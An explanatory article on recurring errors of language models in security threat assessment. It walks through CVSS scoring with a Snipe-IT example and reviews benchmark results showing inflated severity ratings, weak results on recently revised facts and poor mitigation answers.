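# Recurring errors of language models in security threat assessment: inflated severity, outdated knowledge and weak answers on mitigation

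## What is a language model asked to do when it assesses a security threat?

Security threat assessment means judging how serious a software flaw or an attack is, who might be behind it and what defenders should do about it. Most of the raw material is text, such as bug reports, vendors' notices and accounts of earlier break-ins. Collecting and analysing this material produces cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. Security teams and researchers have begun to give parts of this work to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which learn from a very large body of text and answer questions in prose.

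Tests since 2024 have repeatedly found the same errors in language models. Models overrate the severity of vulnerabilities more often than they underrate it. They miss facts that are newer than their training text or rare in it, and they do badly on questions about defences and attackers' tools. Most of the detailed tests used models from 2024 and 2025 that stronger ones have since replaced, so every figure needs a date and the name of the model tested.

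The interest in automation comes largely from the number of vulnerabilities. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that more than 100,000 had been disclosed that year. For each one, somebody may want a severity score, a category, the likely method of attack and a recommended defence. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Following a single flaw from first report to defence introduces them all.

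### From bug report to public record

Snipe-IT is a free program that organisations use to track their computers, software licences and other equipment. Versions before 5.3.8 had an access control flaw because a check on whether the user had permission was missing somewhere in the program. The public record of the flaw came from Huntr, a bug bounty website where outside researchers report flaws to the software's maintainers, usually for a reward.

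According to *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), such a report typically contains an account of the flaw, steps to reproduce it or a small working attack (a "proof of concept"), and a statement of impact in the researcher's own words. The vendor uses the report to reproduce the problem and assign a severity. On Huntr, vendor and researcher agree on a set of severity ratings, and the platform publishes them with the report. Security teams use the word "triage" for deciding which reports are real and which to handle first.

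A publicly disclosed software vulnerability normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with its own number. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and weakness types to these records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, wants to modernise it for AI-powered vulnerability research and has asked for public comment (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

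CVE descriptions can be very short. The one for the Snipe-IT flaw, in the security company Intruder's copy of the NVD data, has two sentences, which give the type of flaw, the product and the affected versions. A reader cannot tell from them which action lacked the check or what an attacker would gain. The description of a later Snipe-IT flaw, CVE-2024-5685, is much more detailed. According to its entry in GCVE's *CWE-862*, a page of a public vulnerability database, users with two particular permissions can promote or demote themselves or others by changing group memberships through the program's API. A model asked to score a vulnerability may therefore receive a full report with a working attack, a detailed paragraph, or almost nothing.

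### The severity score

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system and publishes its specification. Under version 3.1, which most tests of language models use, an assessor gives the vulnerability eight ratings, and a fixed formula converts them into a base score between 0 and 10. A score of 9.0 or higher is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, and 0 is None.

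| Rating | What it describes | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
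| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, but it selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | Harm to secrecy, to correctness and to access | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Scope is the least intuitive of the eight metrics. It depends on which mechanism, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox, controls access to the affected components. Scope is Changed if an attack on one component can affect something under a different mechanism's control. Otherwise it is Unchanged, however severe the damage.

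Assessors write the eight ratings as a line of abbreviations called a vector. The vector for the Snipe-IT flaw begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N, which means that an attacker can exploit it over a network, without special conditions, using an ordinary user account and no help from anyone else. The rest, S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N, means that the harm stays within one security scope, with a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability.

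The formula has four parts:

- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − [(1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if Scope is Changed
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Roundup(Impact + Exploitability) if Scope is Unchanged, or Roundup(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)) if Scope is Changed. A sum above 10 (after the multiplication by 1.08, where it applies) counts as 10, and if Impact is zero or less the base score is 0.

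Roundup means rounding up to the next tenth, so that 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. The same equations appear on NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* page. For the Snipe-IT flaw they work out as follows:

- ISS = 1 − [(1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] = 1 − 0.6084 = 0.3916
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.514
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
- Base score = Roundup(2.514 + 2.835) = Roundup(5.349) = 5.4, which is Medium

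Ordinary rounding would have produced 5.3. A few lines of code can do the arithmetic without error, so judgement is needed only in choosing the vector, where changing a single letter can change the score considerably. If an assessor decided that the missing check exposed everything in the program and rated Confidentiality High instead of Low, ISS would rise to 0.6568, Impact to 4.217 and the base score to 7.1, which is High. Changing only Scope in the original vector would give a base score of 6.4.

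Published scores differ in this way. Intruder shows two scores for another missing-authorisation flaw in Snipe-IT, a primary score of 5.4 and a secondary score of 6.3. The vectors agree on everything except Availability, which is None in the first and Low in the second. The secondary score uses CVSS 3.0, whose base formula differs only in how it defines rounding. Whoever builds a test of language models has to choose one such answer as the reference label, the answer counted as correct, and a model that gave the other would lose marks.

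Under FIRST's rules, the base score assumes a "reasonable worst case" across the places where people run the software. But assessors should limit the impact to a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and they should count only what the attacker gains. For example, if an attacker who could already read the data can now also change it, the assessor records an impact on Integrity and leaves Confidentiality at None.

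The score is reported to one decimal place but is not that exact. A FIRST working group rated real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity groups, and Deloitte & Touche then helped adjust the formula's parameters until the scores roughly matched those groups. The working group accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the intended level. There are 2,592 possible vectors but at most 101 possible scores, so very different vectors can share a score, and a model can reach the right score with the wrong ratings.

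CVSS also measures severity rather than the risk to a particular organisation, a distinction that FIRST makes a heading of its user guide. A Snipe-IT server behind a company firewall and one open to the internet have the same base score. CVSS does provide further ratings for whether attack code exists and how important the affected system is locally, but the NVD assesses only the base ratings and leaves the others to its users, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. CVSS does not measure financial loss or danger to life. US policy has also shifted towards real-world risk. A directive now tells federal agencies to rank flaws by it, and the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dropped its weekly vulnerability bulletin in September 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*. Even a model that reproduced every base score would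 answer only part of the question of what to fix first.

### Weakness type, attack technique and defence

To name the type of programming mistake behind a vulnerability, which a severity score does not explain, analysts use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses. It had more than 900 categories in May 2024. The Snipe-IT flaw belongs under CWE-862, Missing Authorization, which means that the product does not check permission when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action.

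This example is easy because the description names the category. Often the description doesn't, and the analyst has to separate the underlying mistake from its consequences. A description may list three things an attacker could do and mention the coding error only in passing. The label in the database also doesn't always come from the database's own staff. For example, NVD (2025) lists CWE-862 for CVE-2024-2292, another flaw with a Huntr report, and gives huntr.dev as the source of that label.

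The next step is to identify the technique an attacker might use. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a regularly revised catalogue of attack techniques, known attacker groups and their software, and mitigations for each technique. Technique numbers begin with T and mitigation numbers begin with M. The Snipe-IT record does not include a technique, so an analyst would have to infer one. If the organisation had put its Snipe-IT server on the internet, T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application) would be a reasonable guess. One of the mitigations ATT&CK links to T1190 is M1051 (Update Software), which here means installing version 5.3.8 or later.

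Nothing in the record points to a particular group of attackers. To attribute an attack, analysts need evidence from the attack itself, such as the malicious software the intruders used, the servers they controlled and the victims they chose. They compare that evidence with what they know of earlier campaigns.

### CTIBench and AthenaBench

Two sets of test questions, or benchmarks, cover nearly all of these steps, and the same research group led the work on both. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, built five tasks:

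- **Knowledge questions.** GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from pages of ATT&CK, CWE and other standards. The researchers checked about 3,000 by hand, threw out those with several right answers or none that the source page supported, and kept 2,500. (The sources they list add up to only 2,400.)
- **Weakness type.** The model reads the description of a vulnerability and names the CWE category. There are 1,000 items, all from the NVD's 2024 records.
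- **Severity.** The model reads a description and produces a CVSS v3.1 vector, again for 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024.
- **Attack techniques.** The model reads about the behaviour of a piece of malicious software and lists the ATT&CK techniques involved. Half of the 60 items date from 2024 and half from earlier.
- **Attribution.** The model reads one of 50 threat reports in which placeholders replace the names of the attackers and their campaigns, and says who was responsible.

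The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, without worked examples in the prompt and with settings that keep the answers as stable as possible. For the first two tasks, they reported accuracy, the share of right answers. For severity, they used ordinary software to compute the score from the model's vector, which rules out arithmetic errors. They then reported the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the model's score and the reference score, regardless of direction. A model that was always one point too high would therefore get the same result as a model that was one point too high half the time and one point too low the other half. Measuring severity inflation, the tendency to rate threats above the reference label more often than below it, requires counting overestimates and underestimates separately.

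The technique task uses an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model lists wrong techniques or omits correct ones. The score is described as micro-averaged in the study's text but macro-averaged in its results table, and these two ways of combining items can give different scores. For attribution, an answer counts as correct if it matches the group or one of its aliases, and as plausible if it names a related group.

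*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the set and added the missing step, defence. GPT-5 wrote the 3,000 questions in its knowledge test, each with five options. GPT-5 and a Gemini Pro model then tried to answer every question, and people reviewed the ones that either model got wrong. The weakness and severity tasks have 2,000 items each, from vulnerabilities that became public between January and July 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and very short descriptions from these two tasks, so a record as bare as that of the Snipe-IT flaw would have been excluded. The attribution task grew to 100 items.

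The other two tasks have 500 items each. To build them, the researchers took ATT&CK techniques that MITRE had added or revised between January 2024 and July 2025 and had GPT-5 turn each one into a short attack scenario. In the technique task, the model must name the one technique that fits the scenario. In the mitigation task, it must name the defences, and the reference answer is the set of mitigations that ATT&CK links to the technique behind the scenario. In one scenario, an intruder with administrator credentials uses a Windows scheduling command to run a malicious program at three in the morning, then sets up a second job by another route. The expected mitigations are M1018 (user account management), M1026 (privileged account management), M1028 (operating system configuration) and M1047 (auditing).

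Alam and colleagues tested twelve models on AthenaBench: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, one of them with extra training on security texts. They scored mitigation by F1 and most other tasks by accuracy. They also report severity results as accuracy, but calculate them by dividing the mean absolute deviation by 7.7, the difference between the lowest and highest reference scores, and subtracting the result from 1. An average error of 1.54 points therefore gives 80 per cent, which a model could reach without getting a single score exactly right. Each model's combined result is the unweighted average of its results on the six tasks.

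In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all 4,610 CTIBench items and all 8,100 AthenaBench items.

### Evidence in the prompt and facts from memory

The tasks differ in how much of the necessary information is in the prompt. In a severity task, the prompt contains the evidence, and the model mainly has to interpret it correctly. A knowledge question usually comes with only the answer options, so the result depends on whether the model can recall the fact.

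| Task | Items: CTIBench / AthenaBench | What the prompt supplies | What the model must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1,000 / 2,000 | The description and the permitted values of the eight ratings | What each value means under CVSS rules |
| Weakness type | 1,000 / 2,000 | The description | The CWE categories and their numbers |
| Attack techniques | 60 / 500 | An account of the behaviour; in CTIBench also a list of technique numbers | In AthenaBench, the technique and its number |
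| Attribution | 50 / 100 | A report without the attackers' names | How known groups have behaved before |
| Mitigation | none / 500 | The attack scenario | The mitigations ATT&CK links to the technique, and their numbers |
| Knowledge questions | 2,500 / 3,000 | The question and the options | Usually the fact itself |

In the technique tasks, it can matter a lot whether the prompt lists the technique numbers. CTIBench includes the list, so a model that recognises audio recording in an account of a Mac trojan can look up the matching number. AthenaBench does not, so a model might understand the attack and still fail because it cannot recall the technique's four-digit number.

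Berriche and colleagues divide questions differently, into knowledge and analysis, with four language models voting on where each type of question belongs. By that measure, more than 95 per cent of AthenaBench is analysis. But a question that calls for analysis can also depend on memory. In the mitigation task, a model has to identify what the intruder did and then recall which defences MITRE lists for that technique, because it cannot work out the full list from the scenario.

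The distinction matters most when the facts are new. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For CTIBench, Alam and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities from after the tested models' cutoff. This makes a severity task only slightly harder, because a model can still use the description of a CVE that was not in its training data, and the CVSS rules have not changed in the meantime. But if the answer depends on last month's revision of ATT&CK, a model trained on older text lacks that information and may give the old answer with no sign of doubt.

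A closed-book answer relies only on what the model learned in training and what is in the prompt. With retrieval, software first fetches current documents or database records and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts from them instead of having to recall them.

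## Do models overrate severity when they read a short vulnerability description?

In most of the tests that checked, language models given little more than a vulnerability's public description scored its severity too high more often than too low. The average error is usually between one and two points on the ten-point scale. But two of the largest tests did not measure the direction of the errors, and a third study, which gave models program code to read, found no general inflation.

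Many new vulnerabilities now come with little more than a description. The NVD used to add a severity score to nearly every record. Since 15 April 2026 it has done so only for flaws that attackers already exploit and for flaws in software that the US government uses or classes as critical, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026). Anyone who wants an NVD-style score for the rest has to produce it another way.

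### The size of the average error

For the CTIBench severity task, Alam and colleagues gave five models 1,000 descriptions from 2024. Gemini 1.5 came closest to the reference scores, with a mean absolute deviation of 1.09 points. GPT-4 Turbo was off by 1.31 points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1.57, and the larger and smaller Llama 3 models by 1.83 and 1.91.

AthenaBench's severity results look much better because they are percentages. Under the benchmark's formula, GPT-5's score of 85.4 per cent corresponds to an average error of (1 − 0.854) × 7.7, or about 1.12 points.

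| Model | AthenaBench "accuracy" (%) | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 84.7 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.3 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.6 | 1.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 2.00 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged (extra security training) | 71.9 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.1 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.8 | 2.79 |

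The percentages are high because the formula compares each error with the whole range from 2.3 to 10. A program that ignored the description and always answered 6.15 would never be off by more than 3.85 points, so it would get at least 50 per cent. Severity levels are much narrower than that range, and an error of 1.1 points can turn an 8.0 (High) into a 9.1 (Critical). An average error of 1.12 points could also mean that half the scores were exactly right and the other half were off by more than two points.

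On the converted figures, the average severity error fell by only about 0.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and stayed above one point, even though accuracy on AthenaBench's attack technique task rose from 35.8 to 76.0 per cent between the same two models.

Average errors on CTIBench and AthenaBench are not directly comparable, so Gemini 1.5's 1.09 points on CTIBench does not show that it is better at this than GPT-5, which had 1.12 on AthenaBench. Llama 3 70B was tested on both, and its average error was almost a point higher on AthenaBench. The vulnerabilities come from different years. For AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues also left out descriptions of fewer than 30 words, and they preferred the NVD's own score where the organisation that registered the flaw had supplied another. The scoring differs too. Berriche and colleagues found that AthenaBench's released code leaves out any vector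 it cannot read, so an average may cover only some of the answers.

Berriche and colleagues ran the same ten models on both severity tasks and found little agreement between the two rankings. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29. Some models moved by as many as five places. The ten included GPT-5.4 and other models released in 2026, so the choice of test still affects how recent models rank.

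### The direction of the error

An average error doesn't show whether models rate severity too high or too low, so Alam and colleagues also counted overestimates and underestimates separately for CTIBench. All five models overestimated more often than they underestimated, and the two Llama models did so most strongly. Alam and colleagues did not report the direction of errors for AthenaBench, so GPT-5's average error of 1.12 points could reflect mostly overestimates, mostly underestimates or an even mix.

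A count gives a score that is 0.1 too high the same weight as one that is five points too high. The signed error, which Feng and colleagues use in their work on bug bounty reports, avoids this problem. It is the predicted score minus the reference score, so it is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. An average above zero means that the scores are too high overall.

Dixit and colleagues report both kinds of average for 36,325 vulnerabilities from 2024. They took Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on NVD records from 2022 and 2023, a process known as fine-tuning. Its average error regardless of direction was 0.85 points, and its average signed error was +0.33. Together these figures show how much of the error went each way. Let U be the total of all overestimates divided by the number of vulnerabilities, and D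 the same for underestimates:

- U + D = 0.85
- U − D = 0.33
- So U = 0.59 and D = 0.26

Overestimates therefore made up about 70 per cent of the total error. The fine-tuned model rated 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings were right.

Without the extra training, Phi-3.5-mini did far worse. In a sample of 2,000 vulnerabilities, it rated 62.4 per cent Critical, against 13.3 per cent in the NVD. It rated only nine Medium, although nearly half belonged in that category. Some of the error came from inconsistency. The model had to write a vector, a score and a severity level, but the score matched the vector in only 3.4 per cent of cases. When the researchers ignored the level it had written and computed one from the vector, the share of correct levels rose from 20.8 to 43.5 per cent. A small model from 2024 is a poor guide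 to today's best models, but people run models of this size on their own computers.

Methods other than language models can also inflate severity. Dixit and colleagues tested logistic regression, a much older statistical method, using only the words and two-word phrases in each description. When it predicted the eight ratings and the CVSS formula turned them into a score, its average signed error was +0.33, the same as the fine-tuned language model's. It produced about the right number of Critical ratings when it predicted the severity level directly. Another simple method, which predicted the score directly, had an average signed error of +0.08.

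For the simple methods, then, much of the upward bias appeared when they chose each rating separately and then combined them. Ratings that are each likely on their own can form an unlikely vector. The NVD gave 9.8, the most common Critical score, to 10.5 per cent of these vulnerabilities, while logistic regression gave it to 17.7 per cent and the fine-tuned language model to 20.0 per cent.

Scores stop at 10, so a model can overrate a flaw scored 3.0 by as much as seven points, but one scored 9.8 by only 0.2. The fine-tuned model's average error was 0.53 points for Critical flaws, 0.76 for High, 0.92 for Medium and 2.90 for Low. Fewer than 2 per cent of its training examples were Low, which gave it few chances to learn what a minor flaw looks like, and it recognised only 11.4 per cent of Low flaws.

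All these measurements of whether models rate severity too high or too low come from models released before 2026. Berriche and colleagues ran newer models, but they were studying how reliable the tests are, not whether the models' scores were too high.

### The ratings that models get wrong

Because the formula is fixed, a wrong score always comes from at least one wrong rating. On CTIBench, all five models did fairly well on Attack Vector, Attack Complexity and User Interaction, but struggled with Privileges Required, Scope, Confidentiality and Integrity. Alam and colleagues suggest that descriptions often lack the detail needed to rate these four.

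*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with figures for each rating. It used more than 31,000 vulnerabilities published since 2019 and six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. The researchers tried prompts with zero, two, five and ten worked examples on 6,000 vulnerabilities and kept the version with two, which worked best. The models had to give only the eight ratings. The reference labels came from the CVE records.

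For some ratings, one value is far more common than the others, so the researchers compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common value.

| Rating | Baseline (% correct) | GPT-5 (% correct) | Weakest of the six models (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Privileges Required | 49.5 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
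| User Interaction | 63.3 | 89.0 | 75.2 |
| Scope | 67.8 | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4 | 76.1 | 56.5 |
| Integrity | 37.3 | 78.1 | 55.7 |
| Availability | 39.7 | 68.0 | 51.1 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the six models on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 89.4 per cent. GPT-5's 84.7 per cent on Attack Complexity is less than one point better than the baseline of answering "Low" every time, and the other five models did worse than that. Its 78.1 per cent on Integrity is a much better result relative to the baseline, even though the score is lower.

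GPT-5 got 79 per cent of the individual ratings right on average, but a vector is correct only if all eight of its ratings are. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get the whole vector right for about 15 per cent of vulnerabilities. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult descriptions. Dixit and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model that had the advantage of training on NVD answers. It got the whole vector right in 48.8 per cent of cases and got one rating wrong in another 25.5 per cent.

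One wrong rating can change the severity level. The description of CVE-2024-0003 contains the phrases "administrative service" and "malicious user". The NVD rated the privileges an attacker needs as high, which gives a score of 7.2. The fine-tuned model rated them as none and matched the NVD on the other seven ratings, which gives 9.8. When the model got exactly one rating wrong, it was Privileges Required in 38 per cent of cases.

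Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models favoured common values. Several chose Network for Attack Vector when the attacker needed local access, or None for User Interaction when the attack required another person's help. Both mistakes raise the score, but most models also favoured Unchanged for Scope, which generally lowers it. The researchers did not test whether the scores were too high overall, so their study is evidence of frequent errors but not of inflation.

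The six models also made many of the same mistakes. All of them got Availability wrong for 28.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities. With the accuracies they achieved on that rating, unrelated errors would have coincided in this way only about 0.4 per cent of the time. (The exact share needs some caution. The study's corresponding figure for Attack Complexity is 17.9 per cent, which is impossible if GPT-5 got only 15.3 per cent of those ratings wrong.)

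Combining the six models' answers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 78.55 per cent for GPT-5 alone to 79.54 per cent. The researchers did this by training further classifiers on the answers and keeping the best one for each rating. If a security team asks a second model to confirm the first one's rating, agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the rating is correct.

Models may make the same errors because the descriptions leave out something essential, because similar training data gave them the same tendencies, or because the reference label is doubtful. Jafarikhah and colleagues favour the first explanation. They asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample, and its answers included missing information, ambiguous wording and overgeneralisation from similar cases. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, though, because it may sound plausible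 without describing the real cause.

In the same study, adding the affected product and the weakness type to the prompt made almost no difference on 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024. Adding the CVE number improved the results greatly, because the models could recall the published vector instead of working it out. The researchers left CVE numbers out of the main experiment. An organisation that tests a model on well-known CVEs, with their numbers in the prompt, may get better results than the model can achieve on newly disclosed flaws.

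### Short and long descriptions

On CTIBench, the average error fell as descriptions grew longer, but it rose sharply for the longest ones. Alam and colleagues think long descriptions can introduce complications that lead models to misjudge the threat.

Dixit and colleagues also found that accuracy improved as short descriptions got longer, but it did not fall sharply for the longest ones. Their fine-tuned model gave the right severity level for 61.7 per cent of the shortest quarter of descriptions (up to about 194 characters), 74.4 per cent of the third quarter and 73.9 per cent of the longest. Jafarikhah and colleagues, however, report no strong correlation between length and accuracy.

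These results conflict less than they seem to. Jafarikhah and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the data follow a straight line. If accuracy rises with description length at first and then levels off or falls, the coefficient can be close to zero even though very short descriptions lower accuracy.

The shortest descriptions may contain only a product and a type of flaw. The description of CVE-2024-0057 names three Microsoft products and adds "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". It omits what access an attacker needs and how much damage could follow, so a model can only infer these from what is typical of similar flaws. Thirty words come to roughly 200 characters, so AthenaBench's minimum length probably removed many of the descriptions on which models do worst. Its results may therefore overstate how well models do on records with as little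 detail as that of the Snipe-IT flaw.

More text helps only if the model gives it the right weight. In the test by Dixit and colleagues, one Low-rated flaw was a heap overflow, a memory error that is often serious. The last sentence of the description made clear that this one was less serious, but the fine-tuned model still gave it a high score.

### Severity from code and overall threat level

A test with program code shows that models do not always overrate severity. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models snippets of vulnerable C and C++ code, 50 to 300 characters long, and asked for a CVSS score. They wanted to know whether a company could do this with small models on its own computers, without sending confidential code elsewhere. They tested two sizes of CodeLlama2, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss, with GPT-4o-mini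 as a cloud-based model for comparison.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest mean squared error, 3.08, when it was given three worked examples and told to reply with the score alone. This measure averages the squared differences from the reference scores, so large mistakes weigh heavily, and 3.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.75 points. But the reference scores in that run had a standard deviation of 1.79, so a program that always answered with their average, 6.25, would have had a mean squared error of 1.79², or 3.20. GPT-4o-mini was barely better than that. The best results for the larger and smaller CodeLlama2 models, 4.90 and 5.86, were clearly worse than a constant answer.

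The researchers also compared severity levels for 600 snippets from across the scale. The smaller CodeLlama2 model rated most of them Medium, which overrates harmless flaws but underrates the worst. The larger one tended to answer None. It and GPT-4o-mini almost never answered Critical, and GPT-4o-mini rated Critical flaws None or Medium instead. Underrating is the more dangerous error for a security team because it can delay an urgent repair. It may be due more to the task than to the models, since a few lines of code rarely show who can reach them or what the program protects.

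*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025) found that models did tend to overrate overall threat level, a broader judgement than CVSS severity. The researchers tested open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 486 reports from MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share information about attacks. A report may cover malicious software, suspicious internet addresses or a whole campaign. Security experts label each report's threat level High, Medium or Low, and 68.3 per cent of those tested were Low. The prompt defined the three levels but contained no solved examples.

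Wang and colleagues report that the models they tested systematically overestimated severity, often rating low-risk events Medium or High. The most accurate model, Command-R+ (111 billion parameters), scored 31.7 per cent, while answering "Low" every time would have scored 68.3 per cent.

Part of that pattern follows from the mix of reports, because a model that misjudges a Low report can only rate it too high. Random guessing would overrate about 53 per cent of these reports and underrate about 14 per cent. It would also rate a third of them correctly, which is more than any of the models did. Some of the lowest results probably came from answers in the wrong format, since accuracy improved when the researchers replaced the original data files with plainer text.

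Fine-tuning changed how many errors the models made and whether they rated severity too high or too low. After training on 111 reports from each severity level, Llama 3.3 70B reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, and the fine-tuned models' answers came closer to the real proportions of High, Medium and Low. Models trained instead on the full set, in which about two-thirds of the reports were Low, answered "Low" more than 90 per cent of the time and missed many of the serious threats.

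## Why do errors point upwards when a model reads a full bug report?

Feng and colleagues found in October 2026 that models made large errors even when they read full bug reports, usually by rating the flaw too high. Jafarikhah and colleagues recommended richer inputs of this kind, such as working attacks, which should help if models misjudge short descriptions because details are missing. Feng and colleagues blame the errors on a mismatch between how researchers describe flaws and how CVSS defines severity. Researchers often describe what a flaw could lead to, and bug bounty programmes usually pay more for severe flaws, but a CVSS assessor should rate only the harm that the evidence supports.

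### The test on 240 reports

Feng and colleagues collected public reports from Huntr and from HackerOne, another bug bounty platform, and set aside 240 Huntr reports for the test. Each report's reference label was the vector that the vendor and researcher had agreed on. By those labels, 43 reports were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None.

The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so all are well behind today's best. The researchers included small models because a vendor may not want to send an undisclosed report of an unfixed flaw to an outside company.

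The simplest of the four prompts asked only for a score. Another told the model to identify the type of flaw and its impact, assess each of the eight ratings and then calculate the score. The other two were the same prompts with a worked example added. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, so it received only the two prompts without reasoning steps. In total, there were 30 combinations of model and prompt.

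GPT-4o with reasoning steps and the larger Llama 3.1 with reasoning steps and an example did best, each giving the right severity level for 49.58 per cent of the reports. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17 per cent, and an older statistical method based on word frequencies scored 42.92 per cent. With only 240 reports, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points.

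Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's accuracy by only five points. Mistral-7B improved from 13.33 to 36.25 per cent when the prompt included an example, mainly because it gave fewer unusable answers. Without the example, it answered a different question for 116 of the 240 reports.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the four small open models on 4,041 other reports. The best, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 56.25 per cent. They chose the training settings by checking results on the same 240 reports, so this figure probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

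### How often the scores were too high

The range across the 30 prompted combinations was wide:

| Share of the 240 reports | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Score wrong by more than three points | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Wrong by two or more severity levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |

Overestimates were far more common than underestimates overall, but not in every combination. One combination scored 47.9 per cent of the reports too low, so it scored at most 52.1 per cent too high.

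The smallest average error was 1.58 points, compared with a range of 1.09 to 1.91 points on CTIBench's short descriptions. The comparison is rough because the vulnerabilities differ, but there is no sign that the longer text helped.

The mix of reports does not explain the inflation. Half the reports here were High or Critical, whereas most of those in the threat-level test by Wang and colleagues were Low. Always answering "Medium" would have overrated 26 reports and underrated 120. Guessing at random among the four levels from Low to Critical would have overrated about 86 and underrated about 94. The word-frequency method made a different kind of error, putting most reports in Medium and never correctly identifying a Critical one.

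Another possible explanation is that Huntr's labels are unusually low. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 10/16/2024* (2024) gives some evidence against this. It compares 320 individual ratings from Huntr with the NVD's own ratings of the same flaws. Of the 83 that differ, Huntr's rating is more severe in 40 and the NVD's in 43, so neither source is clearly stricter.

A few errors were miscalculations. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama 3.1 wrote a vector that the formula turns into 10.0, then gave the score as 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a figure supposedly recalled from an official calculator, and Llama used an invented numerical weight for Scope. Leaving the arithmetic to software would not correct a vector that is already too severe.

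The inflation also appears outside CVSS. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested models including Gemini and DeepSeek on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which analysts make a few separate judgements that lead to a recommended response. All the models tended to overrate risk.

### Why models almost never answer "Low"

When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none correctly rated the report labelled None. No model answered "Low" more than ten times. Most of the models also rated too many reports High.

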